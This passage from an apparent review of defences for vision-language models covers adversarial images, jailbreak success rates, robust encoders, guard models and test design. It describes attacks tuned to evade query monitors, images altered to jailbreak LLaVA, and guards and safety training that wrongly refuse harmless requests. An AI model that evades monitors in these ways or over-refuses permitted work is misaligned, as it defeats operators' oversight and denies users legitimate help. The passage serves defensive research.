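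Existing attacks were not designed to avoid flags. In the tests on ResNet-50, between 50% and 84% of their queries received the label the attacker was trying to escape, and a real platform would flag these. The team then modified several attacks to cause fewer flags and tried one, RayS, on a commercial detector of explicit images. The original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged.

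If a flagged query is weighted 1 and an ordinary one 0.001, the original attack totals about 172.2. The modified attack makes more queries but totals about 79.3, less than half as much. At seven violations per account, it would use up 12 accounts instead of 25. These numbers of accounts are estimates because the detector imposed no penalties. The changes to the images were also noticeable, at 32 steps out of 255.

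The result means that defenders may not be able to judge how hard an attack is to stop from the number of queries it uses. Davies and colleagues found that their text attack was hard to block in any single interaction but was flagged many times during its search. They recommend that operators monitor batches of interactions as well as individual ones.

### Encoders trained to resist small changes

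Operators who control the model can replace its image encoder with one that small changes affect less. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's image encoder for this purpose with a method they call FARE. For each training photograph $x$, they searched for the altered version $z$ whose embedding moved furthest from the original, then adjusted the encoder to reduce that distance:

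$$\text{loss} = \max_{\lVert z-x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert E_{\text{new}}(z) - E_{\text{CLIP}}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $E_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original encoder, $E_{\text{new}}$ is the retrained one, and $\epsilon$ limits the change as before. The retrained encoder should give a photograph of a dog an embedding close to CLIP's original one, even after someone has tried to make that embedding resemble a bus's. Since the embeddings of unaltered pictures also change little, a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the projector or language model. Retraining the encoder took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

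The team attacked LLaVA-1.5 with full access to the model, including the new encoder. They tried to make it give six chosen captions, testing each on 25 photographs and changing colour values by up to 4 steps. The attack succeeded every time with the original CLIP and never with the version of FARE trained against changes of that size.

This protection weakens as the permitted change grows. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that attacks with chosen captions largely succeeded against FARE again when the permitted change was 8 steps. They argue that keeping the new embeddings close to CLIP's limits how robust an encoder can become. They instead started with an encoder that other researchers had trained from scratch on altered images, using image-text pairs from the web. They then trained LLaVA's projector and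 language model to work with this encoder, using altered images in the second stage of that training too.

The table shows average results for LLaVA under the strongest attack tested, which allowed changes of 8 steps and was meant only to spoil the answer. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| LLaVA's encoder and training | Caption score, unaltered | Caption score, attacked | Correct answers, unaltered | Correct answers, attacked |
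|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Malik and colleagues | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The new method did better than FARE on both altered and unaltered images, but the attack still cut its caption score by more than half. How well training on altered images works also depends on the encoder. In a LLaVA with the original CLIP, this training lowered the caption score on unaltered images to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced the score to zero.

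The loss of accuracy on ordinary images varies by task. On TextVQA, which requires a model to read words in photographs, accuracy fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 31.0% with FARE, a drop that would matter to a user who uploads a receipt. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP and its robust version on difficult natural variation in images, rather than on deliberate attacks, and found that the robust version did worse in most cases.

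*Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses altered images to train both CLIP and LLaVA, whereas *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) retrains only CLIP's image encoder and swaps it into existing models.

Most of these figures concern wrong descriptions. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, using 40 harmful requests and images prepared with full access to each version of LLaVA-1.5.

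| Largest permitted change | Harmful replies with original CLIP | Harmful replies with FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16 steps | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32 steps | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64 steps | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

At 16 and 32 steps, FARE prevented most of the additional answers that the altered image caused. It did not reduce the roughly 13 requests that LLaVA answered without an attack, because that weakness comes from the language model's safety training. The researchers call this test preliminary and say it might overestimate robustness, since better jailbreaks may appear. Malik and colleagues also report much less toxic output from their robust models under attacks with full access to the model.

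A robust encoder does not protect against a plain picture of a restricted subject or a request written in large letters, because it is supposed to represent both accurately.

### Cleaning and transforming images

An operator can also process each image before it reaches the encoder, without changing the model. An adversarial example depends on a precise pattern of small changes, so adding random noise may disrupt the pattern while leaving the subject recognisable. Malik and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. Noise raised LLaVA's performance on adversarial images from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and reduced its performance on ordinary images only slightly.

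To see why the defence worked, they also compared the features that reached the language model from altered and unaltered images. With the original CLIP, the two sets of features had a cosine similarity of 0.53, and adding noise raised this to 0.71. With their robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so adding noise could improve it only slightly.

The defence held up against an attacker who knew that the operator would add random noise and prepared the image to withstand it. However, Malik and colleagues say the gains do not extend to an attacker with full access who adapts to the whole system. Noise is therefore a weak defence for an open model that anyone can study, but it may be more useful for a hosted product. Warning the unprotected model in the text prompt that the image might be altered helped only slightly.

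Some methods also try to restore the picture. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) gradually adds noise until the embedding nearly stops changing, which suggests that the hostile pattern has lost its effect. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then removes the noise. Stopping at that point saves computation and keeps more of the original picture. *CoDefend* (2025) instead trains a network on pairs of altered and clean images and adds a defence on the text side. A network trained on known attacks may do worse on a new one, so the important test is an attack it was not trained on.

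Transformations can also help detect attacks. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes JailGuard, which sends the model several modified versions of a request and compares the replies. A normal photograph of a dog should get similar descriptions each time, whereas a fragile attack may work on one version and fail on another. The survey reports that JailGuard did better than other common defences on collections of image and text jailbreaks. The operator has to generate several replies for each request, and the comparison must allow for harmless differences because VLMs choose words partly at random.

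Cleaning an image works best when the attack depends on fine detail. Noise that leaves a shop sign readable will also leave a FigStep request readable. M-Attack is a harder case than the attacks in these studies because some of its altered images contain faint shapes from the target picture, such as a bus, which may survive cleaning better than an arbitrary pattern.

### Checking image and text together

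A filter that checks image and text separately may accept both a picture of a pineapple and the question "How do I prepare this?", though together they form a restricted request. Guard models check the two together. *OmniGuard* (2025) presents one that takes a safety policy and any mix of text, images, audio and video, and returns a verdict, the categories violated and a written explanation. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks each request or reply against the operator's current rules one by one, so it doesn't rely only on categories learned in training. It also criticises existing tests for rarely measuring whether a guard can catch two harmless parts that become harmful together while still allowing sensitive but acceptable requests.

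Current guards often flag harmless inputs that look partly unsafe. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested guards on 428 harmless image-text pairs in which either the image or the text might look unsafe by itself. A made-up example is a picture of a kitchen knife with a question about chopping onions. PerceptGuard made the fewest mistakes but still wrongly flagged 42.5% of the pairs, while Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78.3%. These pairs were deliberately hard, so ordinary uploads would probably cause fewer false alarms.

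Some guards seem to flag inputs for reasons other than their content. *Omni-UBench* (2026) masked the harmful parts of requests with meaningless content. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, acting as a guard, still flagged 99% of the masked text-image pairs and an average of 87% across all input types tested. A guard that flags nearly everything will catch nearly every attack, so its catch rate means little unless we also know how often it flags masked inputs. GPT-4o-mini did much better but still flagged 19% of the masked texts.

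An attacker may also exploit false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make guards flag safe inputs, using four models, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision. Such an attack could block other people's harmless pictures. This is a reason to test guards for false alarms as well as missed harmful inputs. These guards are themselves VLMs, so an altered image may mislead them as it misleads the model they protect.

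### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a much more accurate detector would flag mostly harmless images if very few uploads were attacks. Suppose a service receives a million images, including ten attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. It would flag about 10,000 harmless images while catching about ten attacks.

| | Images received | Images flagged |
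|---|---|---|
| Attack images | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless images | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flagged image in a thousand is an attack. If the operator blocks every flagged image, it will reject about 10,000 harmless uploads. If people review the flagged images first, they may start to dismiss the warnings because so few are real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% still leaves about 1,000 false alarms. The same detector would be far more useful where attacks are common. If 100,000 of the million images were attacks, about 92% of the flagged ones would be real.

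Counting flags for each account helps defend against query attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who uploads 225 harmless pictures gets about two flags, whereas the original RayS attack got 172 flags from 225 uploads. The operator can set a threshold between these counts and rarely penalise an ordinary user. However, false alarms are not spread evenly across users. A botanist who photographs pine cones might repeatedly trigger a pineapple filter.

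Against an image prepared on surrogate models, the operator still depends on how well the model and its other checks handle a single upload.

### Safety training on images

Developers can train a VLM to refuse restricted requests that arrive partly or wholly as pictures by adding such requests, paired with suitable refusals, to its training data. The model then doesn't have to generalise from refusals it learned from text alone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, notes that developers have to balance this training against excessive refusals. A model that learns to refuse pictures of knives, for example, may also refuse to help people cook.

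Evidence about safety training in current products is mostly indirect, because outsiders cannot compare a hosted model with a version that lacks this training. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared how models handled encoded harmful requests in images with how they handled the same requests as text. Early in 2026, commercial models handled the image versions more safely, even with no added defence. By August the difference had disappeared, which is consistent with changes to the models' safety training, according to the study. Results about a hosted model's safety training can therefore become outdated within months.

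It is also unclear how well this training withstands an attacker with full access. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke open VLMs about as quickly whether or not the underlying language models had received safety training, but that training used text. Repeating the attack on otherwise identical models trained with and without image refusals would show whether training on images protects them better.

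### Checking the output

An output filter checks the model's answer, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. If a grocer's AI assistant is not allowed to give pineapple recipes, the filter can block one whether the customer typed the request, uploaded a photograph of a pineapple or hid the pineapple in a picture of a beach. But the filter cannot catch a wrong answer that looks harmless. If an altered image makes a driving system wrongly report a green light, the report breaks no rule, so the filter has no grounds to block it.

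A related method, ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), converts the image into text so that the model's text-based refusals can apply. "How do I prepare this?" becomes a question about a pineapple, which the assistant has been trained to refuse. This may also work on disguised images, because if the alteration makes the VLM recognise a pineapple, its own caption is likely to mention one. A separate captioning model with a different encoder might describe only the beach.

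*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested the defence ECSO on five frontier VLMs, using harmful requests disguised by encoding. ECSO made almost no difference when the requests were text alone, but it lowered the attack success rate by up to 73 percentage points when the researchers attached an unrelated image with no useful content. They suggest that ECSO behaves differently depending on whether a request includes an image. If so, its check may be effective but skip text-only requests.

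Attacks aimed at the check itself weakened the protection but did not eliminate it. The researchers present the result as an observation about how the parts interact, not as a robust defence. The result also concerns encoded text, so it doesn't establish how well ECSO would handle images altered to match an embedding. Captioning an image and answering again takes extra computation, and a caption leaves out details that a user may have asked about.

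### What a credible test should report

A study should state exactly what the attacker has access to, because the usual labels can mislead. Malik and colleagues call their test of added noise "black-box", although the attacker had the model's architecture, weights and gradients and lacked only details of how the image was processed. Such an attacker is much stronger than someone using a chat window. Here the label makes the defence sound less thoroughly tested than it was, but in another study it could describe a much weaker test.

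The attacker's budget needs similar detail. For a query attack, this means the total number of queries, the number flagged and what happens to an account after a flag. For an attack with full access, it means how long the researchers searched for a working image. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps in their tests with chosen captions and found that attacks with only 500 steps were much less successful, so a 500-step test would have made the unprotected model look safer than it was.

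Tests should also assume that the attacker knows about the defence and tries to defeat it. An attack prepared on the original CLIP is weak evidence of how well FARE resists an attacker who can obtain FARE too. Schlarmann and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Images prepared on OpenFlamingo, another VLM that uses CLIP, reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 with the original encoder but left it at 108.8 with FARE. Attacks through FARE itself reduced the score to 40.9 at the same limit of 4 steps. Results from the transferred images alone would have suggested that the attack had almost no effect.

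A study should test the defence separately on realistic examples of harmless use. For a query monitor, these would include people sending the same photograph twice, and for a guard model they should include acceptable requests about sensitive subjects as well as holiday pictures. The study should report how often the defence blocks or spoils these requests, and estimate how many false alarms this would produce at the expected rate of attacks.

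The measure of success should match the harm that the defence is supposed to prevent. A higher caption score is good evidence that a defence works for a tool that describes pictures to blind users, but not for a filter against dangerous instructions. If the concern is a restricted recipe, the test should count usable recipes with neither attack nor defence, with the attack alone, with the defence alone, and with both. *0%, 45%, or 99%* also tests a blank image as a control, since attaching a picture can by itself change whether a system refuses. In the cases it examined, of the refusals credited to the guardrail, the share the guardrail actually caused ranged from none to nearly all.
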